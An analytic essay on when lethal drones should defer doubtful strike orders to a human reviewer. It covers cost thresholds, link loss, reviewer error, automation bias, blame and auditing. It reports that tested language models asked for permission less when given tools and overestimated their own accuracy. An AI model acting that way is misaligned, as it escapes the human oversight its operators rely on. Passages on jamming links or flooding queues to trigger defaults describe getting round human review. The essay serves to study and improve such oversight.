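Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every deferral. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, point out that the person who receives a case may be better at some cases than at others. In their example, a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment would normally pass these to a doctor, but it should answer itself if the doctor is even worse at them. They call their approach "learning to defer", and prove that the older approach is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same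 on every example.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if all errors are equally bad and asking carries no penalty, the machine should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best guess. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) adds a penalty for asking, in a system where a junior AI agent can escalate to a senior one. If the senior is right 95% of the time and the penalty for escalating is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the junior should escalate its final answer when its chance of being right is below 85%.

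The expert may also have information that the machine lacks. A reviewer at headquarters might have newer reports than the drone but a worse view of the fence. Orders that depend on recent events should then go to the reviewer, and the drone should settle more of the questions about fences on its own.

Mozannar and Sontag also argue against training the machine first and adding deferral afterwards. In their example, a simple classifier trained on its own has to fit two groups of cases and does badly on both. A classifier trained together with its deferral rule leaves one group to the expert and learns to classify the other well. Joint training could help a drone whose onboard computer has room for only a small model. But the model would not have learned to classify the orders it leaves to the reviewer, and it would have to classify them alone if the drone lost contact.

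### The price of waiting

The 0.3 in the main example covers only the reviewer's attention. Waiting for an answer may do no harm, lose the target or leave troops exposed, depending on the task. The table uses a cost ratio of 20 throughout and adds a penalty for each minute of delay.

| Task | Cost per minute | Band if the answer takes 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb a barracks that will still be there tomorrow | 0 | 1.5% to 70% | 1.5% to 70% | 1.5% to 70% |
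| Bomb a convoy that may drive away | 0.02 | 2% to 60% | 2.5% to 50% | 4.5% to 10% |
| Bomb a position firing on friendly troops | 0.1 | 4% to 20% | none | none |

As delay becomes more harmful, the deferral band narrows from both ends, so the drone obeys more orders and refuses more orders without asking. A review is never worth a wait of more than about 33 minutes for the convoy, or six and a half for the troops. The table slightly understates the case for deferral because it counts delay as harmful for every order, even though delaying an unlawful attack does no harm. If delay is counted as harmful only for lawful orders, the upper limit for the troops rises from 20% to 40%. A careful designer would also give that task its own cost ratio.

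How long an order waits depends on how many others the drones have deferred. At one order a minute, a single reviewer would need 14 hours for the 844 deferred in the main example. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for a language model that shares a queue of human experts. The model should defer when the expected loss from its own error is greater than the loss from the review and the extra waiting, including the delay to later questions. Even if we ignore that delay, a convoy order with ten others ahead of it should have a deferral band of 2.5% to 50%, and with 33 ahead of it the drone should not defer.

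Saketos and colleagues also point out that the system learns the right answer only for the questions it defers. If it becomes overconfident about one kind of question, it stops deferring those questions and gets no answers that could correct it. Their algorithm therefore treats the model as unreliable until completed reviews show otherwise, so it defers more at first. An army that checks only deferred orders has the same problem. It would not find out about the 14 unlawful orders that its drones carried out unless somebody investigated the strikes.

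The order in which the reviewer answers questions also matters. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several agents that share one human, where each unfinished task has its own cost per period. If every task is waiting only for the human's answer, the human should answer the most urgent question first. But in general, no ranking based on each task separately is always best, because answering one question delays the others. Their method estimates these delays for pairs of tasks, and in simulations it cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules.

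Agents in this model can keep working while they wait, and Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can be a reason to ask sooner. A drone with a 20-minute flight ahead of it could send its question before take-off, wait for the reply in flight without losing time, and withdraw the question if its camera provides the answer first. Reviewers also get tired, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) adjusts deferral to the human's accumulated workload.

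### A delayed nuclear response

Waiting can be useful even if nobody reviews the order. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, considers an American president who has minutes to respond to a warning of a nuclear attack. The president could fail to answer a real attack or launch missiles because of a false alarm. Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thinks both disasters are more likely when the only choices are to launch immediately or do nothing.

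He proposes a third choice, which he calls "decide under attack". The president would order a response that starts a few hours later, using submarines, bombers already in the air and any land-based missiles that survive. The president could cancel the order if the warning turned out to be false, which would probably be clear within a few hours because a real attack would have arrived by then. The main drawback is that an enemy could destroy most of the land-based missiles before they launched, although the president could still order an immediate response if the evidence was certain.

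Winnefeld's default is to fire, so the response would go ahead if the attack killed the president. He wants enemies to know this so that they gain nothing by striking the leadership first. He accepts that disaster could follow if a false warning and a launch order coincided with the loss of the command system, or of a president with no successor at hand, but he considers the odds minuscule. That may be too optimistic, because a cyberattack, which he mentions as one possible cause of a false warning, might also disable the system needed to cancel the response.

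### When no answer comes

A drone also needs a default in case its link to the reviewer fails. If the link is down for all 10,000 orders in the main example, the drones still handle the clear cases in the same way, but the default applies to the other 844. The table leaves out any loss from trying to reach the reviewer.

| What happens to orders in the deferral band | Effective threshold | Unlawful orders carried out | Lawful orders refused | Total cost |
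|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer decides | – | 14 | 3 | 534 |
| No link, and the drone carries them out | 3.43 | 82 | 3 | 1,649 |
| No link, and the drone refuses them | 1.41 | 14 | 779 | 1,056 |
| No link, and the drone goes back to a single threshold | 1.89 | 27 | 291 | 833 |

The default is therefore a hidden threshold. A manufacturer could test its drones with a working link and truthfully report that they carried out only 14 of 100 unlawful orders, even if the same drones would carry out 82 with the link cut. Evaluators should repeat the whole test with the link cut.

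Anyone with a jammer can also trigger the default by cutting the drones' link to the human reviewer. If the drones refuse when they lose contact, an enemy can protect a barracks by making it look as if it might be civilian, perhaps with a painted playground, and then jamming the link. If they obey, jamming no longer protects the barracks, but a commander who expects the reviewer to object has a reason to cut the link himself. If the review queue has a limit, an enemy could also trigger the default without a jammer, by making dozens of ordinary targets look doubtful until the queue is full.

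Going back to the single threshold has the lowest expected loss of the defaults in the table, and an enemy would gain less from jamming than if the drone refused every doubtful order. Jamming would not be evidence that a building like the one at Minab is military, because a jammer at a naval base also covers the school next door. Elsewhere, if jamming were five times as common around barracks as around schools, it would lower a 10% chance that an order is unlawful to about 2%, and the drone should carry out the order.

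A drone that loses contact should use the single threshold rather than always refuse. Nobody can undo the bombing of a school, but someone can still bomb a barracks tomorrow, and that difference is a good reason for a high cost ratio. Since the threshold already takes that ratio into account, a rule of always refusing would count the difference twice. The rule would also be disastrous for a machine that intercepts missiles, where a few seconds without an answer amount to a refusal.

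### Questions, second looks and smaller steps

Asking a human for a decision is different from asking for a fact. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates the two in 156 scenarios about everyday tasks such as managing files and making purchases. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. A drone that asks whether it may bomb a building, perhaps because it is unsure whether six civilian deaths would be excessive, needs a decision from someone with authority. If it asks when the target record was last checked, someone with access to the records can tell it, and it can then decide for itself.

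Combining a request for permission with a question causes trouble. When a model paused to send the user a message, Pochampally replied with a fixed approval, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The model then acted in 117 of 120 cases where the message only requested permission, but in only 75% of cases where it also requested information and a third of those where it included a question about timing. If a drone sends the message "Shall I attack now or wait until the courtyard is empty?", a reviewer in a hurry may press "approve" without answering the question. Each message should therefore contain only one request.

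Agents are not yet good at asking for facts. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes or contradicts information in programming and database tasks, and reports that leading agents rarely ask for help at the right time. It also warns against asking too often, since using an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand.

Before deferring, the machine can often check something itself. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a small model that carries out a step when its estimated chance of failure is low, makes one limited check when the chance is moderate, and hands the step to a stronger model when the chance is high. Destructive actions require more confidence.

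Suppose that an order has a 10% chance of being unlawful, and that another pass with the camera adds a loss of 0.05 and correctly identifies a barracks or a school 95% of the time. If the new images show a barracks, the chance that the order is unlawful falls to 0.6% and the drone carries it out. If they show a school, the chance rises to 68% and the drone defers. The expected loss is 0.19, compared with 0.3 for deferring immediately, and the reviewer sees only 14% of such orders. If the camera were right only 90% of the time, the extra pass would not reduce the expected loss.

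The machine can also do something smaller or easier to undo, such as following the convoy without attacking it. This uses some fuel but keeps the attack possible while the reviewer decides. Pochampally tested whether reversibility affects models' willingness to act, for example by comparing moving a file to the Trash with deleting it permanently. Models acted less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model, though some of the paired scenarios also differed in other ways.

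In six cases, a model did something narrower or safer than the proposed action, and both human reviewers judged the result safer than that action but not equivalent to it. Evaluators should therefore record partial actions in a separate column, as they do deferrals, rather than count them as obedience.

### Whether models know when they are uncertain

The two-threshold rule needs a reliable value of q, especially near the lower limit of 1.5%. Suppose the drones estimate the odds that an order is unlawful at a quarter of their true value. They then defer only about 305 orders and carry out 30 unlawful ones, more than the 27 they would carry out with accurate estimates and no reviewer. The total cost, about 687, is still lower than without deferral, but an army that added a reviewer mainly to protect civilians would have left them worse off.

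Gondil tested a related kind of self-knowledge by having models predict their own refusals, with the model's later refusal as the signal. Discrimination was good overall, with a d' of 2.4 to 3.5, but d' fell to between 0.5 and 2.1 for requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Detecting uncertainty is most important for deferral in those cases.

Only some models give confidence ratings that are useful for deciding when to defer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest rating for 85% of requests, and those predictions were 98.3% accurate, so a system could send the other 15% to a human. Llama 3.1 405B was only 76.3% accurate at its highest rating, below its overall accuracy of 80%. Llama's d' of 3.29 was slightly higher than Sonnet 4.5's, so good discrimination does not guarantee useful confidence ratings. GPT-5.2 gave its highest rating to 80% of its wrong predictions, so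 a system that deferred only on lower ratings would miss most of its errors.

Gondil measured whether models know what they will do, but deferral depends on whether they know how likely they are to be wrong. Even perfect self-prediction would not be enough for a drone, because a model could correctly predict, with complete certainty, that it will carry out an order to bomb a school.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, come closer to this. They asked eight models to predict human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either act on the prediction or escalate it to a human. In most runs, they also told the models how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. They estimated how high this accuracy had to be before each model acted at least half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, from the same company.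 For two other models it was above 100%, meaning that they would usually escalate even if the rule were always right. In 66% of the conditions tested without the accuracy figure, the models behaved as though they overestimated their own accuracy.

Telling a model how much worse a wrong action is than an escalation can help, but may not be enough by itself. If a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, a model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. Stating this ratio raised the share of correct choices by Qwen3.5-9B only from 62% to 64%, while stating it and switching on step-by-step reasoning raised the share to 79%. After the researchers trained the model to write out the calculation, it made almost no mistakes, even on a type of task absent from its training. But the prompt supplied the accuracy figure, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. A drone's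 prompt will not usually include a comparable figure, such as the chance that a building is a school. When the researchers left the figure out, the model made up estimates and its score fell to about 84%.

Models may also defer less in practice than in a test. Pochampally gave ten models the same 48 scenarios twice, first asking them to judge a proposed action and then giving them tools to do the task. Every model asked the user less often when it had the tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but stopped to ask in only 4.2% of the tasks. The cause is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways. For example, the second never mentioned permission.

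Explicit rules seem to help models decide when to defer. The three models that Pochampally tested were at least 97% accurate when a written policy determined whether to act or ask. An army could therefore list the orders it always wants a human to see, such as any strike within 200 metres of a school, although the drone would still have to recognise the school.

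## Checking the human reviewer and who answers for the decision

Deferral lowered the total cost in the main example from 833 to 534, but only because the reviewer never made a mistake. Suppose instead that the reviewer stops 70% of the unlawful orders that the drones defer and wrongly blocks 5% of the lawful ones (these rates are also invented). About 21 of the 68 deferred unlawful orders then go ahead, in addition to the 14 that the drones carry out without asking. The total cost rises to about 983, so the army would do better with drones that never defer.

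Part of the problem is that the deferral band, which was set for a perfect reviewer, is too wide for this one. If an order has probability q of being unlawful, deferring it now has an expected loss of 0.35 + 5.95q. This is the sum of 0.3 for the review, 20 × 0.3q for the risk that the reviewer approves an unlawful order, and 0.05(1 − q) for the risk that the reviewer blocks a lawful one. The expected loss is still 20q for carrying out the order and 1 − q for refusing it, so deferral is now the best choice only when q is between 0.025 and 0.094, compared with 0.015 to 0.7 before.

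| | No deferral | Perfect reviewer | Fallible reviewer, old band | Fallible reviewer, new band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders deferred | 0 | 844 | 844 | 393 |
| Unlawful orders carried out | 27 | 14 | 34 | 25 |
| Lawful orders stopped | 291 | 3 | 42 | 164 |
| Cost of reviews | 0 | 253 | 253 | 118 |
| Total cost | 833 | 534 | 983 | 772 |

With the new band, deferral is worthwhile again, though it saves only about a fifth of what it saved with a perfect reviewer. If the engineers kept the old band, a reviewer who wrongly blocked 5% of lawful orders would have to stop at least 81% of the unlawful ones before deferral saved anything.

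No order is worth deferring to a reviewer unless the reviewer's H − FA is greater than D(R + 1)/R, where D is the cost of a review and R is the cost ratio. Here that threshold is 0.315, and the reviewer's H − FA is 0.65. A reviewer who approved everything would score zero. With such a reviewer and the old band, 82 unlawful orders would go ahead and the total cost would be about 1,902, close to the 2,000 for drones that cannot refuse at all.

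### One system with two thresholds

The reviewer also has a d' and a criterion. An H of 0.70 and an FA of 0.05 give a d' of 2.17 and a c of +0.56, so this reviewer needs a lot of evidence before blocking an order. That seems a poor fit for an army that considers a wrongful compliance 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If the equal-spread model holds for the reviewer and the band stays the same, the total loss would be lowest if the reviewer stopped 91% of the unlawful orders and 21% of the lawful ones. The loss would then fall from 983 to about 815 with no change in the reviewer's d'. Resetting the band to suit a reviewer who blocks orders this readily would lower it to about 736.

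Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the same kind of problem in automated factories, cockpits and power stations, where an automatic alarm alerts a human who checks the data and confirms or rejects the warning. They treated the alarm and the human as a single detection system and found that the best alarm threshold for the whole system depends on how the human monitors. It is not the threshold designers usually choose, which gives the alarm alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods expected large gains from setting the threshold with the human's workload in mind.

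Each extra alarm takes the reviewer's attention from the others. At one order a minute, the 844 deferrals in the old band fill 14 hours. With only 393 deferrals in the same 14 hours, the reviewer has just over two minutes for each. If the extra time raised the share of unlawful orders stopped from 70% to 85%, and each review still counted as a loss of 0.3, the total loss would fall from 772 to about 716. Testing the drones without the reviewer would not reveal this reduction.

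Sorkin and Woods also assumed that the alarm and the human watch partly correlated channels. The calculations above more generously assume that the reviewer is equally good at judging every order in the band. If the reviewer sees only the target record and camera images that the drone has already used, the orders that mislead the drone will tend to mislead the reviewer too. Shared assumptions can have the same effect. Anna Rosalie Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), gives the example of a disabled civilian whose unusual gait leads software to flag a threat. An officer who finds the same gait suspicious is unlikely to notice the error.

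### Rare targets

Reviewers miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured this in 2005. Their observers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

The same thing happens to experts doing their real jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the 100 showed cancers, but they were added slowly enough that only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session.

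| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | +0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. The criterion moved in the expected direction, and with only 50 cancers, the difference in d' is small enough to be due to chance. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so the rarity of cancer was not the only difference.

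*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. When targets were rare, observers' criteria rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while d' did not change significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

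The drones' filter partly helps the reviewer, because 8% of the deferred orders are unlawful (68 of 844), compared with 1% of all orders. But some kinds of unlawful order may still be extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees doubtful proportionality cases might still miss a school that the target record lists as a barracks.

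Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. So an army that told its reviewer after each strike that the building had been a barracks might make the reviewer more willing to approve the next strike.

Researchers disagree about why observers miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention, based on a study of 60 people who searched for rare and common targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty answers, which people often correct if given the chance. Letting the reviewer withdraw an approval until the weapon is released may therefore be a simple remedy when a drone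 has a 20-minute flight ahead of it.

### Ignored alarms and misplaced trust

A reviewer who barely looks at each order may be responding sensibly to the job. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) describes a laboratory experiment that gave people a tracking task and varied the share of warnings that were true. People responded quickly when most warnings were true and mostly slowly when few were. Their strategies were close to optimal given the bonuses and penalties. If an army rewards its reviewer for clearing the queue, and eleven out of twelve deferred orders are lawful, it should expect quick approvals. Telling the reviewer to be more careful will not help much while the rewards stay the same.

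Machines should not necessarily raise few alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching for aircraft on a collision course. The pilots had help from an alert that was wrong about a quarter of the time. In one experiment it made as many misses as false alarms, and in the other, four false alarms for every miss. With the second version, pilots complied with the alert less but detected conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that alerts prone to misses harm performance enough to justify some extra false alarms.

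However, about half of the aircraft in those experiments were on a collision course, so even the second alert was right 72% of the times it sounded. Only 8% of the drones' deferrals concern unlawful orders. The pilots' tolerance of false alarms is therefore weak evidence about how a reviewer would respond to deferrals that are nearly always false alarms.

Reviewers can also trust a machine too much, which is called automation bias. This matters if the drone sends a recommendation along with its question. Kahn and colleagues, whose experiment comes next, cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving the drone could therefore make its reviewer more prone to automation bias.

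Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of similar age and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. In most trials, an AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice, which could be wrong, and they could change their answer.

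In the easier trials, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Those percentages include trials where the advice was correct. For trials where it was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when testing was still under way (4.6%). The civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases.

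Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice at about the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1% respectively. The analysis seems to include trials where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, so these rates may not show widespread distrust. Each cadet had five easy trials and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them, which makes roughly 524 trials across all cadets, and the analysis covers 516. A cadet who answered correctly, received advice that agreed and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

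The result about wrong advice is more convincing, although the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. Nobody knows whether West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets were also students identifying aircraft for a little course credit, not officers with hundreds of orders to review. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case where distrust was the problem. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

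How the machine presents its evidence can help with both problems. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises three Canadian experiments on aids that help soldiers tell friends from enemies. Users' trust in an aid often did not match its reliability, but that trust still guided how much they used the aid. Users discriminated better when the display showed reliability as a graphic that visibly degraded. A reviewer's screen could similarly fade the target record as it gets older.

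### Who is to blame

Suppose the drone defers the order to bomb the building beside the naval base. The reviewer, who has 40 other orders waiting, sees "barracks" in the target record and approves the order. The building is actually a school, and at least four people contributed to the deaths caused by the strike.

The commander chose the target and relied on an old record. Deferral does not excuse this, because the commander gave the order before anyone else was involved. But deferral may make the commander feel less responsible, and a commander who expects someone else to check the target has less reason to check it first.

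The reviewer made the last decision. Greipl notes that the law of war addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a person who approves a deferred strike seems to fit that description as well as the commander does. But the reviewer's responsibility depends heavily on what information they had. A reviewer who ignored a clear picture of a playground is in a different position from one who never received it.

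Whoever set the deferral band decided how many orders would reach the reviewer. If that person had seen the table above and kept the old band, they would have expected about 34 unlawful strikes, 21 of them approved by the reviewer, without knowing which strikes would be unlawful. Criminal liability usually depends on what a person knew or intended about a particular act, so criminal law deals poorly with this kind of foresight, even though nobody else had as much influence over the number of unlawful strikes.

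The developer answers for the machine's discrimination and for what appears on the reviewer's screen. A developer who hid a low d', or designed a screen that left out the drone's own images, would deserve a large share of the blame, and much more than one who honestly reported the limits to an army that then ignored them.

Early reports about Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected combatants, said that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted. If they are right, the problem was the threshold rather than the operators' review. They also argue that if an army instructs its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation's decision, not the operator's bias.

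In practice the reviewer is the easiest person to blame, because the log records their name and the time of their approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator closest to an accident can take the blame despite having had little control over the system, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

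Hindsight also makes it harder to judge a reviewer fairly. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic, but all six readers in the laboratory found the same seven of them. An investigator who had only the laboratory readings might conclude that the clinic's radiologists had been careless, although both groups came from the same pool of experts. Investigators of a bombed school will have plenty of time and will already know that something went wrong. A fairer method is to put the same order, with the same evidence and time limit, into the queues of other reviewers who don't know about the strike. If most of them approve it, the conditions explain the approval better than any failing of the original reviewer.

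An army can therefore partly measure whether deferral restores human judgement or only moves blame, by comparing the reviewer with a switch that approves every order. With the fallible reviewer and the old band, replacing the reviewer with the switch would let through another 48 unlawful orders, so the reviewer's judgement affects which orders are approved. If a hurried reviewer already approves nearly everything, the switch would change almost nothing except the name recorded in the log.

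A good score does not settle how to share responsibility, because a reviewer can discriminate well overall and still have had no chance of getting a particular case right. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes agency in military AI as spread over several places and networked systems, and presents this as a basic legal and ethical difficulty that better interfaces will not remove. That seems right about blame, but it is less clear that it matters for prevention, since an army can fix the reviewer's screen and the deferral band without first agreeing on who was at fault.

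### Whether a refusing machine lets people obey the law

Holland Michel (2026), in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, objects to machine refusal even when it works. He argues that preventing someone from breaking the law is different from enabling them to comply with it. A commander who deliberately follows the law could have broken it and chose not to. If a drone refuses a commander's unlawful order to attack a school, the school survives, but the commander made no such choice and has neither quite complied with the law nor quite broken it. Holland Michel calls this "some third thing" and thinks the problem gets worse as machines become better at applying legal rules, because people then have less influence over whether their side obeys the law.

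He grants that the practical consequences might be identical, so pointing out that the drones save lives does not answer him. The best reply is that people can comply with the law by arranging in advance for something to stop them. A driver who fits a speed limiter because she knows she gets impatient is still trying to obey the speed limit. Likewise, a commander who asks for drones that can refuse, knowing that target records go out of date, is trying to obey the law and has found a good way to do it. Most of the unlawful orders that worry such a commander are mistakes, so a drone that refuses one is doing what the commander wanted.

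This reply works less well for a commander who did not choose the drones and would rather bomb the school. But even then nothing seems to be lost, because the commander made a deliberate choice by giving the order, and a court can still judge that choice. Human subordinates who refuse an unlawful order, as is their duty, also stop a commander from committing a crime, and few people think this damages the commander's agency in a way that should matter legally.

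One version of the worry does depend on consequences. Commanders who rely on the drones to catch unlawful orders may stop looking for them. In the main example without deferral, the drones carry out 27% of the unlawful orders they receive. Commanders would have to give about 370 unlawful orders instead of 100 before these drones carried out as many as drones that always obey. Commanders could therefore become much more careless before the drones lost their advantage, though an army would not want them to.

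Deferral seems to answer the objection only in part, because it gives the choice between obeying the law and breaking it to the reviewer and leaves the commander in much the same position as before. With a perfect reviewer, the drones refuse only 21 orders outright and pass 844 to a person. The reviewer's choice also has to be a real one. A reviewer with no time, no pictures and a strong expectation of approval is hardly following the law deliberately by pressing a button.

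The settings with the lowest expected loss make this harder. When engineers reset the band for the fallible reviewer, outright refusals rise from 21 to about 208, because the drones now refuse orders that are more than 9.4% likely to be unlawful instead of asking about them. Anyone who shares Holland Michel's concern would have to accept the higher expected loss of the old band or find better reviewers. Greipl doubts that extra time and similar safeguards will be enough, because software also influences how people see a situation long before they approve anything.

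### Auditing the reviewer

An army can measure a reviewer's H and FA by adding orders whose status it already knows to the reviewer's ordinary work. The ordinary orders alone are not enough, because the army seldom finds out which approved orders were unlawful. Evans and colleagues suggest using their own method as a routine audit. They gave the inserted mammograms fictitious names and histories and kept the results out of official records, and no radiologist reported recognising one during normal work. Airports similarly use software to project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

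For drones, the army must first ensure that an approved test order can never reach a real weapon. It also needs to insert both lawful and unlawful test orders, or it would reward a reviewer who blocked everything. It should insert them slowly, because adding 50 of each kind to the 844 deferred orders would raise the unlawful share from 8% to 12.5%, which could make the reviewer look better than usual.

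A slow audit takes a long time to estimate H precisely. If a reviewer stops 35 of 50 unlawful test orders, the 95% interval for H runs from 56% to 81%. If the reviewer stops 140 of 200, the interval still runs from 63% to 76%. The army can pool results across reviewers to judge its procedures, but it should be cautious about ranking individuals.

Test orders may also improve reviewers' performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a T among L shapes when only 10% of displays contained one. Scattering 50 extra displays with a T among the 250 real ones raised the share of real targets students found, without adding false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the extra displays contained the matching kind. An army that tested its reviewers only with orders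 involving schools might therefore do little to help them notice a hospital. The benefit is also uncertain outside the laboratory. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram.

Adding a second reviewer, however, can raise the total cost. Suppose two reviewers like the one in the example judge every deferred order independently and either can block it. Together they stop 91% of unlawful orders and wrongly block about 10% of lawful ones. If this doubles the cost of a review to 0.6, the total cost with the best band is about 807, compared with 772 for one reviewer. A second reviewer would make more sense for a small group of orders where a mistake would be especially serious.

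For every deferred order, the army should log how long the reviewer had, how many other orders were waiting, which images and records were on the screen, and which ones the reviewer opened. The logs help decide who is to blame after a mistake and can also prevent mistakes. If reviewers stop 85% of unlawful test orders when the queue is short and 50% when it is long, the army learns how many orders it can safely defer. It should compare test orders of similar difficulty, because reviewers will approve easy ones faster.

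Finally, the reviewer needs real power to refuse. In the example with the old band, the reviewer wrongly blocks 39 lawful orders, and commanders will complain about them. If the reviewer responds by halving that number without discriminating any better, about eight more unlawful orders go ahead. Commanders could also take a blocked order to a second reviewer, much as they could reword one for the drone. If the two reviewers judged independently, an unlawful order's chance of approval would rise from 30% to 51%. A block should therefore stay attached to the order when the commander resubmits it, and only a named person who has seen the reviewer's reasons should be able to overrule it. If the reviewer's own commander gave the order, that person should be someone else.
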